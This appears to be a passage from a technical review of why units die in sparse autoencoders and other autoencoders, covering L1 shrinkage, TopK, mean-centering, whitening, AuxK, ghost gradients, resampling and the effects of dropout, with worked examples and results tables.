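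Konda and colleagues argue that the bias affects both whether a unit fires and how strongly. A negative bias keeps the unit silent on most inputs, but it also lowers the activation on the inputs the unit does respond to. A longer filter can correct for this at only one feature strength. Suppose the encoder and decoder share their weights and the bias is −0.5. A filter of length 1.133 then reconstructs a feature of strength 2 correctly, but it turns a strength of 1 into 0.72 and a strength of 3 into 3.28. Konda and colleagues conclude that such autoencoders do badly on data that vary continuously in many directions.

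The researchers replaced the bias with a threshold, as in JumpReLU, but used the same fixed value for every unit. After further training with labels, the resulting features classified 64.1% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. A contractive autoencoder reached 63.9% when they removed its biases after training, far better than with its original sigmoid activations. Much of the harm from negative biases therefore seems to have come from using them in the finished network.

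### Weight L1 and the all-zero unit

Now let weight L1 count the decoder's weights as well as the encoder's. Start with a unit whose weights are all zero, then give it the filter εp and the decoder vector εq, where p and q are fixed lists of numbers and ε is small. If its bias is zero, the unit adds this to the copy:

εq · max(0, εp · x) = ε²q · max(0, p · x)

The reconstruction therefore improves by at most an amount proportional to ε², while the penalty grows in proportion to ε. For small enough weights, the penalty exceeds the improvement, however small λ is. With the other units held fixed, the all-zero unit is a local minimum. No small change in its weights lowers the loss, though a large one might.

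Giving the unit a positive bias doesn't avoid this, since the output bias c already adds the best constant to the reconstruction. The same argument applies to sigmoid units.

For example, let the unit have one encoder weight and one decoder weight, both equal to ε, and suppose the unit reduces the reconstruction error by 0.5ε². With λ = 0.01, the L1 penalty on the two weights is 0.02ε. The penalty is four times the reduction in error at ε = 0.01, but only 0.4 times the reduction at ε = 0.1. Gradient descent shrinks both weights to zero if they start below 0.02 and enlarges them if they start above it, so whether the unit survives can depend on its initial weights.

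A weak penalty on squared weights doesn't create this trap, because the penalty is also proportional to ε². A weak L1 penalty on the encoder alone doesn't create it either if the decoder vector is nonzero, because the improvement is then also proportional to ε.

Weight L1 also discourages rare features more than activation L1 does. The penalty on a unit's weights is the same whether the unit fires on every input or on one in a million, but the unit's reduction in error is averaged over all inputs. Suppose a feature of strength 2 appears in one input in 1,000. Leaving it out adds 0.004 to the average squared error, while a unit with one encoder weight and one decoder weight, both equal to 1, adds a penalty of 0.02 when λ = 0.01, so the total loss is lower without the unit. If the feature appeared in one input in ten, leaving it out would add 0.4, and the loss would be lower with the unit.

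### Why L1 keeps one of several similar filters

Suppose two units have decoder vectors d₁ and d₂ of length one, and the cosine of the angle between them is ρ. The input is a feature of strength s that lies exactly along d₁. Unit 1 takes the activation s − λ/2, which leaves a reconstruction error of (λ/2)d₁. Unit 2 should fire only if the dot product of d₂ with this error exceeds λ/2. The dot product is ρλ/2, which is less than λ/2 whenever ρ is below 1. So even at ρ = 0.99, under an L1 penalty on activations, unit 1 alone represents the feature and unit 2 stays at zero.

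Both units fire if the input is a mixture containing more than λ/(2(1 + ρ)) of each direction, or about λ/4 when the two directions are nearly parallel. If such mixtures never occur and no input lies closer to unit 2 than to unit 1, unit 2 may die.

Adding a penalty on the squared activations, with weight μ, changes the outcome because it penalizes one large activation more than two smaller ones with the same sum. For s = 2, λ = 1, ρ = 0.9 and μ = 0.1, the best activations are 1.2 and 0.2, compared with 1.5 and 0 without the squared penalty. With the same s, λ and μ, the second unit fires whenever ρ is above about 0.79. Using an elastic net on the activations therefore keeps similar units active together but makes the code less sparse.

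Prabhushankar and colleagues gave this reason for using the elastic net, but they applied it to weights. The result they rely on comes from regression, where the penalty acts on the coefficients that combine fixed predictors. In the decoder, those coefficients are the activations. For a penalty on encoder weights, the matching argument is that when several pixels carry nearly the same information, L1 may keep the weight of one, while the elastic net spreads the weight over all of them. However, they first transformed their patches to remove the correlations between pixels. Neither argument fully explains why their elastic-net filters were so much easier to read.

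### The feature starvation account

In *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026) argue that similar decoder vectors are a main cause of death under L1. For any set of decoder vectors, each input has a best sparse code. A slow search could find that code, but an SAE's encoder has to predict it with a single layer of weights. This is difficult if some decoder vectors are nearly parallel, because the best code then changes sharply with the input. With two active units and ρ = 0.99, moving the input by 0.1 can move the code by 1.

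A single layer can follow such changes only if its weights are very large, and Chaudhry and colleagues argue that gradient descent tends not to produce them. They argue that it instead pushes the pre-activations of the affected units below zero, where they stay because the gradient is zero. They call this feature starvation. Their theorems cover only the best code, and they argue informally, without a proof, that an unstable code leads to dead units.

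One remedy, the adaptive elastic net SAE (AEN-SAE), makes two changes to the loss. First, it adds a penalty on squared activations, which limits how fast the best code can change with the input. The distance between two codes is provably at most 1/(2√(2λ₂)) times the distance between their inputs, where λ₂ is the strength of this penalty. Second, it gives each unit its own L1 strength, based on a running average of the unit's activations. A unit with a high average gets as little as 1% of the basic L1 penalty, so its activations shrink less, while a unit with a low average gets up to ten times the basic penalty.

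Neither change clearly explains why fewer units should die. In their largest experiment, Chaudhry and colleagues set λ₂ to 0.0001, which allows the code to move about 35 times as far as the input. Without this penalty, the code for the pair of units with ρ = 0.99 moves only 10 times as far as the input, so the limit hardly affects it, though it may matter when many similar units are active together. The individual L1 strengths should cause more units to die, since they raise the threshold for weak units. Chaudhry and colleagues recognize this danger and wait 4,000 training steps before adjusting the strengths. But when they explain their results, they write that frequently active units get the higher penalty, which contradicts their formula.

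The method was tested on artificial data with highly similar features, on Pythia 70M, and on Llama 3.1 8B, a larger model from Meta. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the data that the autoencoder's copy reproduces.

| Data | Active units, approx. | Dead: TopK | Dead: AEN-SAE | Explained variance: TopK | Explained variance: AEN-SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | 16 | 97.7% | 40.9% | 0.47 | 0.51 |
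| Artificial | 32 | 96.5% | 41.0% | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Pythia 70M | 16 | 2.3% | 6.6% | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Pythia 70M | 32 | 13.9% | 1.3% | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Pythia 70M | 128 | 12.0% | 3.1% | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 88.0% | 55.4% | 0.51 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 128 | 80.3% | 39.3% | 0.66 | 0.47 |

The new method usually leaves fewer dead units, but it reconstructs the activations less well on both language models, and the difference is large on Llama. It doesn't eliminate shrinkage either. On Pythia with 128 active units, its reconstructions had 88% of the original magnitude, compared with 95% for TopK. Chaudhry and colleagues ran TopK without the usual measures against dead units, which makes it a weak baseline. More importantly, TopK has no L1 penalty, so its dead units aren't evidence of how L1 silences units. Plain L1 shrank activations on Pythia by about 25% with 22 active units.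 Chaudhry and colleagues leave it to later work to test whether people can interpret the additional live units.

### Units still die without shrinkage

Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, found that a weaker L1 penalty can leave far more units dead than a stronger one. They trained L1 autoencoders with 196,608 units on one layer of Gemma-7B, a Google model, and regularly reset units that had almost stopped firing. With λ at 0.00009, 98% of the units were alive, and the shrinkage measure, on which 1 means none, was 0.81. With λ at 0.00001 and the same learning rate, the measure was 1.02 but fewer than 5% of the units were alive. The researchers call the deaths "unpredictable". The soft-threshold rule accounts for the shrinkage here, but something else must have caused most of the deaths,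 because L1 pressure should kill more units when the penalty is stronger.

Their gated SAE uses the same filter direction to calculate whether a unit fires and how strongly. The L1 penalty applies only to the first calculation, so it no longer shrinks the strength. Raters, who mostly did not know which design they were judging, found the features about as interpretable as those of ordinary L1 autoencoders. Gated units still died, and the number varied between runs. Two runs on another Gemma layer, with the same λ, learning rate and number of units, ended with 36% and 85% of their units alive.

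When Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues froze the directions of an L1 autoencoder and corrected only the shrinkage in its activations, its reconstruction improved a little but stayed well short of the gated design's. The L1 penalty had evidently also made the autoencoder learn worse directions.

JumpReLU uses a threshold to separate whether a unit fires from how strongly it fires. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) explain in *Jumping Ahead* that a ReLU unit that fires weakly on the wrong inputs can stop doing so only by lowering its bias, which also weakens its correct responses. A threshold avoids this shrinkage but can still remove weak features. With a penalty of λ for each active unit, encoding a single feature of strength s in full adds λ to the loss, while leaving it out adds s², so the unit should fire only if s is above √λ. With λ = 1, a feature of strength 2 keeps its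 full strength, but one of strength 0.9 disappears, although an L1 penalty on activations with the same λ would have kept it at 0.4.

A JumpReLU unit can still get stuck, because it passes no gradient to its filter while it is below its threshold. The threshold gets an approximate gradient, but only from pre-activations in a narrow window around it, so a unit that always stays below that window cannot recover this way either. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) trains JumpReLU units with an extra loss meant to revive dead ones. In the gated design, by contrast, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues no longer needed to reset dead units once they multiplied each activation in the L1 penalty by the length of its decoder vector.

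Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) tested TopK autoencoders for shrinkage in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*. They kept the decoder and the set of active units fixed and searched for the activations that best reconstructed the input. These activations were on average larger than the encoder's in L1 autoencoders but not in TopK autoencoders, so TopK had no systematic shrinkage.

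But units still die under TopK. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) notes that a unit stops receiving a gradient once it falls outside the top k, even if its pre-activation is positive. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of units died without countermeasures, which reduced the share to 7% in an autoencoder with 16 million units. In their L1 autoencoders, they either reset dead units or raised the penalty gradually, and these autoencoders ended up with about as many dead units as the TopK ones, or fewer.

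## Units that are dead before training, and methods that revive them

An autoencoder can have thousands of dead units before its first training step. Simon, Adams and Zou argue in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* that the data cause these deaths. They trained TopK autoencoders with identical settings on the activations of two models. Almost no units were dead on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, but 72% were dead on AlphaFold3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules. The share can also vary widely between layers of the same model. It ranged from over 80% in early layers of ESM3, a protein model, to under 20% in later ones.

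### How the average input silences units

Let μ be the average of all inputs. Any input x is then μ plus its difference from μ, and since the biases start at zero, the pre-activation of unit i is

zᵢ = wᵢ · μ + wᵢ · (x − μ)

Simon and colleagues call wᵢ · μ the shift, which is the same for every input, and wᵢ · (x − μ) the signal, which varies. If a unit's shift is far below zero, no input's signal is large enough to make it fire, so it is dead. If the shift is far above zero, the unit fires on every input.

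Suppose the inputs have 1,000 dimensions. One is always about 1,000, and the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. A filter of length one with a weight of −0.01 on the large dimension has a shift of −10. The other dimensions produce a signal with a standard deviation of about 1. If that signal is normally distributed, its largest value over 100,000 inputs is about 4.26, which is too small to offset the shift, so the unit never fires. With a weight of +0.01, it always fires. Only units with a weight between about −0.004 and 0.004 fire on some inputs but not others. Random weights in 1,000 dimensions are typically around 0.03 in size, so only 11% of units fall in that range. About 45% are dead, and the rest fire on every input.

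The general case depends on a single ratio:

γ = ‖μ‖ / ‖σ‖

Here σ is the list of standard deviations, one for each dimension. In the example, γ is about 32. For random filters of length one in n dimensions, the shifts of different units have a standard deviation of ‖μ‖/√n, and a unit's signal has one of about ‖σ‖/√n. Over N inputs, the strongest signal is about C standard deviations, where Φ(C) = 1 − 1/N and Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution below z. For N = 100,000, C is about 4.26. A unit is dead if its shift is below −C‖σ‖/√n, and when one works out how many shifts fall that low, √n cancels:

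P(dead by ReLU) = Φ(−C/γ)

The formula gives 0.001% at γ = 1, 20% at γ = 5 and 39% at γ = 15. The result never exceeds 50%, because half of all random filters have a positive shift. The number of test inputs matters much less than it does for rare units. At γ = 5, the result is 23% with 10,000 inputs and 17% with a million.

Under TopK, a unit can also die because it is never among the k largest. When γ is high, the shifts of different units lie so far apart that the signals hardly change the ranking, and nearly the same k units win on every input. For m units, let t = Φ⁻¹(1 − k/m), the level that only k of the m shifts exceed, measured in standard deviations. Then

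P(never in the top k) ≈ Φ(t − C/γ)

This total includes the units that are dead because of the ReLU. With k = 64 and 8,192 units, t is 2.42, so about 94% of units are dead at γ = 5 and 98% at γ = 15. As γ grows, the share approaches 99.2%, which leaves 64 units alive. The approximation is close only when γ is above about 3.

### The formula on 454 layers

Simon and colleagues first tested the formula on artificial data in which they could set γ. The share of dead units always rose with γ, and for ReLU it closely followed the formula's curve. They then measured 454 layers from 19 models of language, images, proteins and DNA. Across these layers, the rank correlation between γ and the share of units dead before training was 0.82 for ReLU and 0.89 for TopK, where 1 means identical rankings.

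These correlations depend on how γ is measured. Simon and colleagues first rescaled all inputs to the same length, because a few very long inputs inflate σ and make γ look small. Rescaling is reasonable because multiplying an input by a positive number doesn't change which units rank highest. But it affects the correlation a lot for some models. Across the layers of DINOv3-7B, a large image model, the correlation between γ and the share of dead units is −0.61 without rescaling.

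The formula also predicts too many ReLU deaths in some layers, mostly in protein models, because real signals can have more extreme values than a normal distribution. In one ESM3 layer, the strongest of 100,000 signals was typically 8 standard deviations, rather than the 4.3 expected from a normal distribution. That is enough to activate a unit that the formula counts as dead.

### Why training revives some units quickly and others hardly at all

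A dead unit gets no gradient, so it can fire again only if something else in the autoencoder changes. For units that are dead by TopK, the change comes from the live units whose filters point along μ. Once these live units learn to reconstruct the average, their activations fall. This lowers the activation needed to enter the top k, and other units begin to fire. In the artificial data with γ = 20, this happened within about 200,000 steps.

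The same fall in activations pushes some live units below zero, making them dead by ReLU. Simon and colleagues call this collateral death. At γ = 20 it cancels about half of the revivals, and at γ = 30 nearly all of them. In a late layer of Stable Diffusion 3.5, an image generator, the share of units dead by TopK fell by 79 percentage points while the share dead by ReLU rose by 76. The total share of dead units barely changes during such a period, although most of the dead units are different ones.

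A unit that is dead by ReLU has to wait for the shared bias, which the autoencoder subtracts from every input before encoding. If this bias reaches μ, the shifts disappear. When Simon and colleagues froze it, these units stayed dead throughout training. When they let it learn, its progress depended on γ:

| γ | Share of μ that the bias had learned |
|---|---|
| 5 or less | about 99% after 200,000 steps |
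| about 20 | about 90% after 2 million steps |
| 30 or more | 50% to 70% after 2 million steps |

With γ at 30 or more, between 75% and 90% of units were still dead after 2 million steps.

The bias learns slowly for two reasons. First, Adam, the usual optimizer, typically changes a parameter by no more than about the learning rate in one step. If an input dimension is always 1,000, changing a weight by 0.001 moves the pre-activation by 1, but the shared bias has to change by the full 1,000, which would take some 10 million steps at a learning rate of 0.0001. Second, the live units reconstruct the average first, which removes most of the error that would have moved the bias. When Simon and colleagues froze all the weights to check this, the bias learned 99% of μ within 120,000 steps at γ = 20, compared with 87% after a million steps of normal training.

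So γ predicts how many units start out dead, but recovery also depends on the absolute size of μ. AlphaFold3 and one ESM3 layer both have a γ of about 15, and about 98% of units were dead at the start on both. The average activation of AlphaFold3 is 160 times as long. After the same amount of training, 98% of its units were still dead, compared with 83% for ESM3. (The 72% for AlphaFold3 comes from a different set-up.)

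### Mean-centering

Mean-centering addresses this by subtracting the average from the start. The shared bias is set to the centre of the data before training, which adds no extra computation when the autoencoder runs. This reduced the share of units that were dead before training from 83% to almost none on ESM3, and from 98% to under 5% on AlphaFold3. It made little difference to trained autoencoders for GPT-2 and Pythia, which have a low γ. This is better evidence for the explanation than the correlations are, because centering changes μ without changing the variation around it.

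The number of dead units depends on which centre is subtracted from the inputs. In 4 of the 19 models, a few inputs with enormous activations pull the arithmetic mean away from the rest. They hardly move the geometric median, which is the point with the smallest total distance to all inputs. In one layer of ModernBERT, a language model, 55% of units were dead without centring, 89% after subtracting the arithmetic mean, and none after subtracting the geometric median.

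Simon and colleagues also tested whether the extra live units were useful. They counted how many of 187 known biological concepts had at least one matching unit in an autoencoder trained on ESM3. A unit matched a concept if its F1 score for that concept was above 0.7. F1 is high only if the unit fires on most cases of the concept and on little else.

| Units | Concepts found without centering | Concepts found with centering |
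|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 61 | 100 |
| 4,096 | 69 | 121 |
| 8,192 | 73 | 127 |

The smallest centred autoencoder found more concepts than the largest uncentred one. Centring the smallest autoencoder added 39 concepts, and then quadrupling its size added 27. The count includes only concepts that an earlier study had found with at least moderate accuracy in a related protein model, so it can't show whether the other units represent anything.

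The result for artificial data doesn't have this problem, because the true features are known. Simon and colleagues compared each true direction with the closest one the autoencoder had learned. The average cosine similarity was 0.97 with centering and 0.38 without.

### When the data vary in too few directions

Centering left most units dead on Evo1, a model trained on DNA. It reduced the share of units that were dead before training from 96% to 73%, and about 58% were still dead after training. TopK caused all of the remaining deaths.

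Evo1's activations have 4,096 dimensions, but four directions contain 99% of their variance. An extreme case shows why this leaves units dead. If centred inputs vary only along one direction u, each pre-activation is wᵢ · u multiplied by the input's position along u. The k units with the largest wᵢ · u then fire on every input with a positive position, and the k units with the most negative wᵢ · u fire on every input with a negative position. With k = 64, only 128 of 8,192 units can ever fire, and the other 98% are dead no matter how many inputs are tested.

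Whitening removes these deaths by rotating the data onto their main directions of variation and rescaling each direction to the same variance. In every model that Simon and colleagues tested, no units were dead before training after whitening. But whitening also changes what the autoencoder learns to reconstruct, because a direction that had a thousandth of another's variance now counts just as much in the loss, even if it contains mostly noise.

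Simon and colleagues recommend whitening when the effective rank, roughly the number of directions that contribute substantially to the variance, is below about 2% of the number of dimensions. Their results suggest this rule is too broad. Of the eight layers they list below this threshold, five still had 21% to 73% dead units after centering, but the other three had at most 2.3%. No listed layer above the threshold had more than 1% dead units after centering.

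Wang and colleagues (2025) had already linked dead units to low-rank activations in language models' attention blocks, which move information between tokens. As Simon and colleagues describe it, Wang's remedy leaves the data unchanged and initializes all filters and decoder vectors in the space spanned by the directions of highest variance, by default the top 768. This works when many of those directions have similar variance. On Evo1 it helped only when the number of directions was cut to one or two, so that thousands of units started on the same line or in the same plane.

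### Resampling, ghost gradients and AuxK

Older methods wait for units to die and then try to revive them. Bricken and colleagues overwrote dead units, a method called resampling:

1. At training steps 25,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000, they listed the units that had not fired in the previous 12,500 steps.
2. They computed the loss on 819,200 random inputs.
3. For each dead unit, they drew one of these inputs, with a probability proportional to the square of its loss. An input with three times the loss of another was nine times as likely to be drawn.
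4. They scaled this input to length one and made it the unit's decoder vector.
5. They gave the filter the same direction, with a fifth of the average length of the live filters, and set the encoder bias to zero.
6. They reset the optimizer's memory of past gradients for all these weights and biases.

The new unit fires on inputs that the autoencoder reconstructs badly. Its short filter keeps its first activations weak, so it does not disrupt the other units. Bricken and colleagues report that resampling lowered the loss, produced more units that were likely to be interpretable, and worked better than giving dead units new random weights. They do not report how many units were dead with and without resampling. The loss still jumped after each round of resampling, and training broke down if they resampled too often.

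Resampling would probably work badly at a high γ unless one centres the data first, because it would turn dead units into redundant ones. At γ = 15, the cosine similarity between a typical input and μ is about 0.998, so filters copied from different inputs would be almost identical and would fire on everything.

Ghost gradients, which Jermyn and Templeton introduced at Anthropic in 2024, give dead units an artificial gradient instead of resetting their weights. The autoencoder first reconstructs the input. The dead units are then trained to reconstruct the remaining error, using an exponential function in place of the ReLU. Since the exponential is never zero, even a unit with a negative pre-activation gets some gradient.

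AuxK applies the same idea to TopK autoencoders. Gao and colleagues marked a unit as dead once it had not fired for 10 million tokens. For each input they computed the error of the normal reconstruction, e = x − x̂. From the dead units, they took those with the largest pre-activations, typically 512 of them, and used only these to compute a reconstruction ê of the error. The full loss was

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + α‖e − ê‖²

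with α usually 1/32. This made training about 10% more expensive. A dead unit now gets a gradient without having to enter the top k, and the gradient turns it towards whatever the live units have missed.

Gao and colleagues combined AuxK with an initialization that points each filter in the same direction as its decoder vector, so that a new unit fires on inputs it can help to reconstruct. They credit the reduction in dead units mostly to using both. The fall from up to 90% dead units to 7% is not a controlled comparison, since the 90% comes from an autoencoder with 2 million units on GPT-2 and the 7% from one with 16 million units on GPT-4.

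Bouchacourt and Brison (2026) give a cleaner comparison, from medical search, in *Explanations that Transfer*. They trained TopK autoencoders on text embeddings, lists of numbers that each represent a whole query or document, to find relevant documents and explain why the system had chosen them. With 9,216 units on embeddings from Google's Gemini, 29.4% of units were dead at k = 64 and 14.1% at k = 128. AuxK reduced these shares to 0.4% and 2.0%. The results varied a good deal between the three training runs for each setting, but by far less than these reductions.

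However, search results on the collection used for training were about the same with and without AuxK. Bouchacourt and Brison also made ten comparisons on other collections. Seven showed no clear difference, and three showed worse results with AuxK. In the largest drop, a standard score for the ranking of results fell from 39.6 to 33.1 out of 100. Reviving units with AuxK therefore did not help in the way centering did on ESM3, though search quality and the number of concepts found are quite different measures.

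The explanation based on μ doesn't fit the dead units found by Gao and colleagues or by Bouchacourt and Brison very well, because both groups set the shared bias to the geometric median before training. Bricken and colleagues list several other conditions that increase the number of dead units, including a high learning rate, small batches, too many training steps and repeated passes over the same data. Bouchacourt and Brison trained for 100 passes, which may have contributed to their dead units.

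### Why AuxK fails when γ is high

AuxK still applies a ReLU to the dead units before they reconstruct the error. Suppose the error is 0.3 in one direction and a dead unit's decoder vector points that way. With a pre-activation of 0.1, the auxiliary loss is (0.3 − 0.1)² = 0.04, and training raises the activation to reduce it. With a pre-activation of −0.1, the ReLU returns zero and the unit gets no gradient, just as in the main loss. AuxK can therefore help a unit whose positive pre-activations are too small for TopK to select, but not one whose pre-activation is negative on every input.

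In Simon and colleagues' experiments, AuxK did not make the bias learn any faster, but it did reduce the number of units dead by ReLU by preventing collateral death. It gave units entering the competition enough gradient to stay above zero. This worked up to a γ of about 20. By γ = 30, collateral death was as common with AuxK as without it, and most of the units dead by ReLU had been dead from the start.

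In an autoencoder trained on a middle layer of ESM3, where γ is about 8, about 75% of units were dead without any remedy, 25% with AuxK and close to none with centering. In a run on artificial data with γ = 40, however, AuxK reduced the number of dead units to about the level of the centered autoencoder after some 800,000 steps. Very long training may therefore revive more units than the explanation suggests, at least on small artificial problems.

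Ghost gradients reach units with negative pre-activations, but they did not prevent deaths caused by μ either. Simon and colleagues suspect, but haven't confirmed, that the exponential causes this failure. At a pre-activation of −0.1 the exponential is 0.9, but at −10, the shift in the earlier example, it is 0.00005, which leaves almost no gradient.

### Deaths that centering does not prevent

Simon and colleagues mainly studied TopK, which has no penalty on activations, so their results don't contradict the account of how L1 silences units. They also trained a centered ReLU autoencoder on Stable Diffusion 3.5, with L1 penalties of several strengths on the activations. No units were dead at the start, but with the strongest penalty about 80% were dead by the end. Centering cannot address deaths of this kind, but ghost gradients helped somewhat.

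With JumpReLU, centering reduced the share of dead units from 63% to zero on the image model DINOv2-L. It also removed all dead units on AlphaFold3 and Evo1, but more than 640 units fired on each input, compared with a target of 64. In those two cases, the autoencoders had no dead units because they were far less sparse than intended.

The evidence on learning rates is less clear. Simon and colleagues write that a high learning rate can kill over 90% of units with or without centering. The experiment they cite seems to contradict this, since fewer than 6% of units were dead in the centered autoencoders at every learning rate they tried. Bricken and colleagues also name high learning rates as a cause of dead units, but they base this on general experience, not a controlled test.

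The optimizer can also kill a unit that has just started to fire again. Adam divides each step by a running average of the size of past gradients, and this average shrinks towards zero while the unit is silent for a long time. With the usual settings, the first gradient after such a silence produces a step about three times the normal size. Adam also keeps moving in the same direction for a while, even if the unit has gone silent again, so a single firing can change a weight by up to 30 normal steps. If the change lowers the pre-activation, the unit may never fire again. Wang and colleagues reduced these deaths with SparseAdam, a version of Adam that updates its running averages only when a unit has a gradient.

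## What dropout does to hidden units

In a network of linear units, dropout provably leaves no unit dead. Autoencoders with ReLU units can still have dead filters after training with dropout. The noise that the random masks add to training might explain these dead filters, but the masks' average effect doesn't.

### Dropout as a penalty

Let θ be the probability of keeping a unit. Dividing the activations of the kept units by θ during training has the same effect as shrinking the weights after training. With θ = 0.5, a mask either doubles an activation or sets it to zero. This leaves the average activation over masks unchanged, but the variation between masks adds to the reconstruction error.

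Mianjy, Arora and Vidal (2018), in *On the Implicit Bias of Dropout*, calculated the extra error for a network with one hidden layer, no biases and linear units, so that hᵢ = wᵢ · x. They assumed whitened inputs. Averaged over inputs and masks, the loss is

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ ‖wᵢ‖² ‖dᵢ‖², with λ = (1 − θ)/θ

Here x̂ is the copy without dropout, and λ measures the amount of dropout, with a value of 1 at θ = 0.5 and 0.25 at θ = 0.8. *On Dropout and Nuclear Norm Regularization* (Mianjy and Arora, 2019) points out that the second term is the variance of the copy under random masks. Doubling a filter and halving its decoder vector leaves this term unchanged, so the network can't lower it by rescaling, whereas rescaling can lower an L1 penalty on activations.

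If the encoder and decoder share their weights, the penalty becomes λ Σ ‖wᵢ‖⁴. Mianjy and colleagues prove that all filters then have the same length at every minimum, local or global. The proof uses the fact that rotating the whole set of filters mixes the linear units without changing the reconstruction. If one filter is longer than another, some rotation makes their lengths more equal, which lowers the sum of fourth powers. An autoencoder needs at least one nonzero filter, so all its filters are nonzero at every minimum. A linear unit with a nonzero filter responds to its inputs, so no unit is dead.

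When the encoder and decoder have separate weights, the product of a unit's encoder and decoder weight norms, ‖wᵢ‖‖dᵢ‖, is the same for all units at every global minimum. Mianjy and colleagues checked this by training linear networks with 80 inputs, 120 outputs and either 20 or 80 hidden units. Over 50 runs, the products quickly became equal, and faster with more dropout.

### Why dropout rewards copies

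The simplest case is an input consisting of a single number with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. With shared weights, unit i multiplies this number by wᵢ on the way in and again on the way out, so the loss is

(1 − Σ wᵢ²)² + λ Σ wᵢ⁴

If r units have equal weights, the loss reaches its minimum, λ/(r + λ), when their squared weights add up to r/(r + λ). At θ = 0.5, the minimum is 1/2 for one unit, 1/3 for two and 1/11 for ten. Each additional unit lowers the loss even though it does the same job as the others.

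The masks show why. With a single unit, the copy is perfect half the time and missing the other half, so the average squared error is 1/2. With two units, the best squared weight is 1/3 for each, and each kept unit contributes 2/3 of the input:

| Units kept | Probability | Copy of an input of 1 | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| both | 1/4 | 4/3 | 1/9 |
| one | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/9 |
| neither | 1/4 | 0 | 1 |

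The average error is 1/3. The second unit halves the chance that the copy is missing completely, and this outweighs the loss of accuracy in the other cases.

Dropout also keeps units with very small weights from dying. Suppose the first unit has the weight that would be best if it were the only unit, w₁² = 1/2, and the second has a weight of 0.1. Adding the second unit lowers the loss from 0.5 to about 0.49, and gradient descent increases its weight. An L1 penalty on all the weights could instead shrink that weight to zero.

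With more than one input dimension, filters can have equal lengths without being copies. For two whitened inputs and four units, two pairs of identical filters give a loss of 2/3 at θ = 0.5, and so do four filters spaced 45 degrees apart. The penalty depends only on the lengths, so it is the same for both arrangements.

This changes when the data vary much less in some directions than in others. Mianjy and Arora's results cover this case. Suppose the data vary along two directions with standard deviations of 3 and 0.5, and the network has two linear units. At θ = 0.5, using one unit for each direction gives a loss of about 4.6. Using both for the stronger direction gives 3.25, even though the weaker one is then not encoded at all. The best network encodes the weaker direction only if its standard deviation is more than a third of the stronger one's. Dropout can therefore produce a redundant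 unit where the network could have encoded a second feature. With 256 units, the threshold in this example falls from a third to 1/257, so the effect matters mostly when the network has few units.

### Dead filters with dropout

The evidence for dead filters comes from networks with ReLU units. In *Adversarial Dropout for Supervised and Semi-supervised Learning*, Sungrae Park and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 256 ReLU units on MNIST, with a dropout rate of 0.5 on both the inputs and the hidden units. Some of the filters they show are black squares, which they call dead filters. When they plotted the activations of all units on 1,000 test images, the peak at zero was higher with dropout than without it, and they attribute part of the peak to dead units. Ayinde, Inanc and Zurada also found some dead filters with dropout in their 2019 comparison.

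Neither the picture nor the plot shows how many units were dead. The caption doesn't explain the colour scale, and the plot combines the activations of all units, so it doesn't distinguish dead units from live ones that are often inactive. Counting the zeros separately for each unit would help, although 1,000 images are too few to tell dead units from ones that rarely activate.

Park and colleagues proposed a variant called adversarial dropout. It starts with a random mask and estimates how each hidden unit affects the error. It then switches off some of the units that reduce the error and switches on some that increase it, up to a limit on how much the mask may change. Removing some of the most useful units gives the others more to learn. The variant produced fewer dead filters and sharper, more local features, while the peak at zero activation was even higher. Park and colleagues conclude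 that more units respond to something, but each to fewer images. The variant probably keeps weak units alive rather than reviving dead ones, because a dead ReLU unit outputs zero whether or not the mask keeps it.

Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues (2014) had earlier reported results more favourable to dropout. In *Dropout*, they also trained an autoencoder with 256 ReLU units on MNIST, but applied dropout only to the hidden units, again with θ = 0.5. With dropout, the filters showed edges, strokes and spots in different parts of the image, whereas without it no single unit seemed to detect anything meaningful. Reconstruction errors on test images were similar with and without dropout.

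Srivastava and colleagues explain the improvement by co-adaptation, in which units correct one another's mistakes. Dropout discourages this through the penalty. Suppose one unit draws a line with strength 5 and another removes 4 of it, leaving a line of strength 1. At θ = 0.5, and with decoder vectors of length one, the masks add 25 + 16 = 41 to the average squared error. A single unit that draws the line with strength 1 adds only 1. Dropout therefore heavily penalizes units that draw something and leave others to erase most of it, and without such units each filter is more likely to show something that is actually in the image.

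The average activation also fell, from about 2.0 without dropout to 0.7 with it. This drop alone is weak evidence of sparsity, because the network can lower its activations by rescaling, without making them sparser. The plot of individual activations is better evidence, since it has a sharp peak at zero with dropout and a large hump away from zero without it.

Srivastava and colleagues don't report how many of the autoencoder's units were dead. They do comment on dead units in restricted Boltzmann machines, an older type of network that uses binary units to learn a probability distribution over its inputs. Dropout seemed to leave very few dead units in these networks compared with ordinary training, though the features were coarser.

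One difference between the two autoencoders is that Park and colleagues also masked the pixels. A unit can then fire during training but never fire on complete images afterwards. In the four-pixel example, unit 2 never fires on a complete image if its bias is −1.2. Dropout at a rate of 0.5, as Park and colleagues define it, doubles the values of the pixels it keeps. If both bottom pixels are 1 and the mask keeps both, the weighted sum rises from 1 to 2 and the unit fires with an activation of 0.8, so it learns from masked images. Nobody seems to have checked whether masking the pixels caused the black squares, but counting dead units with and without the masks could test this.

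### Where the linear theory stops applying

The theorem about equal lengths makes several assumptions that don't hold for these autoencoders. MNIST images aren't whitened, but this matters little here because Mianjy and Arora extend the formula to data with unequal variances by including the variances in the length of each filter. The ReLU and the bias matter more. A ReLU unit can have a long filter and still be dead because its bias is too low, so equal lengths no longer guarantee that every unit responds. The proof also fails, because it relies on mixing hidden units with one another without changing the reconstruction, which isn't possible with ReLU units. Mianjy and colleagues leave ReLU networks to future work.

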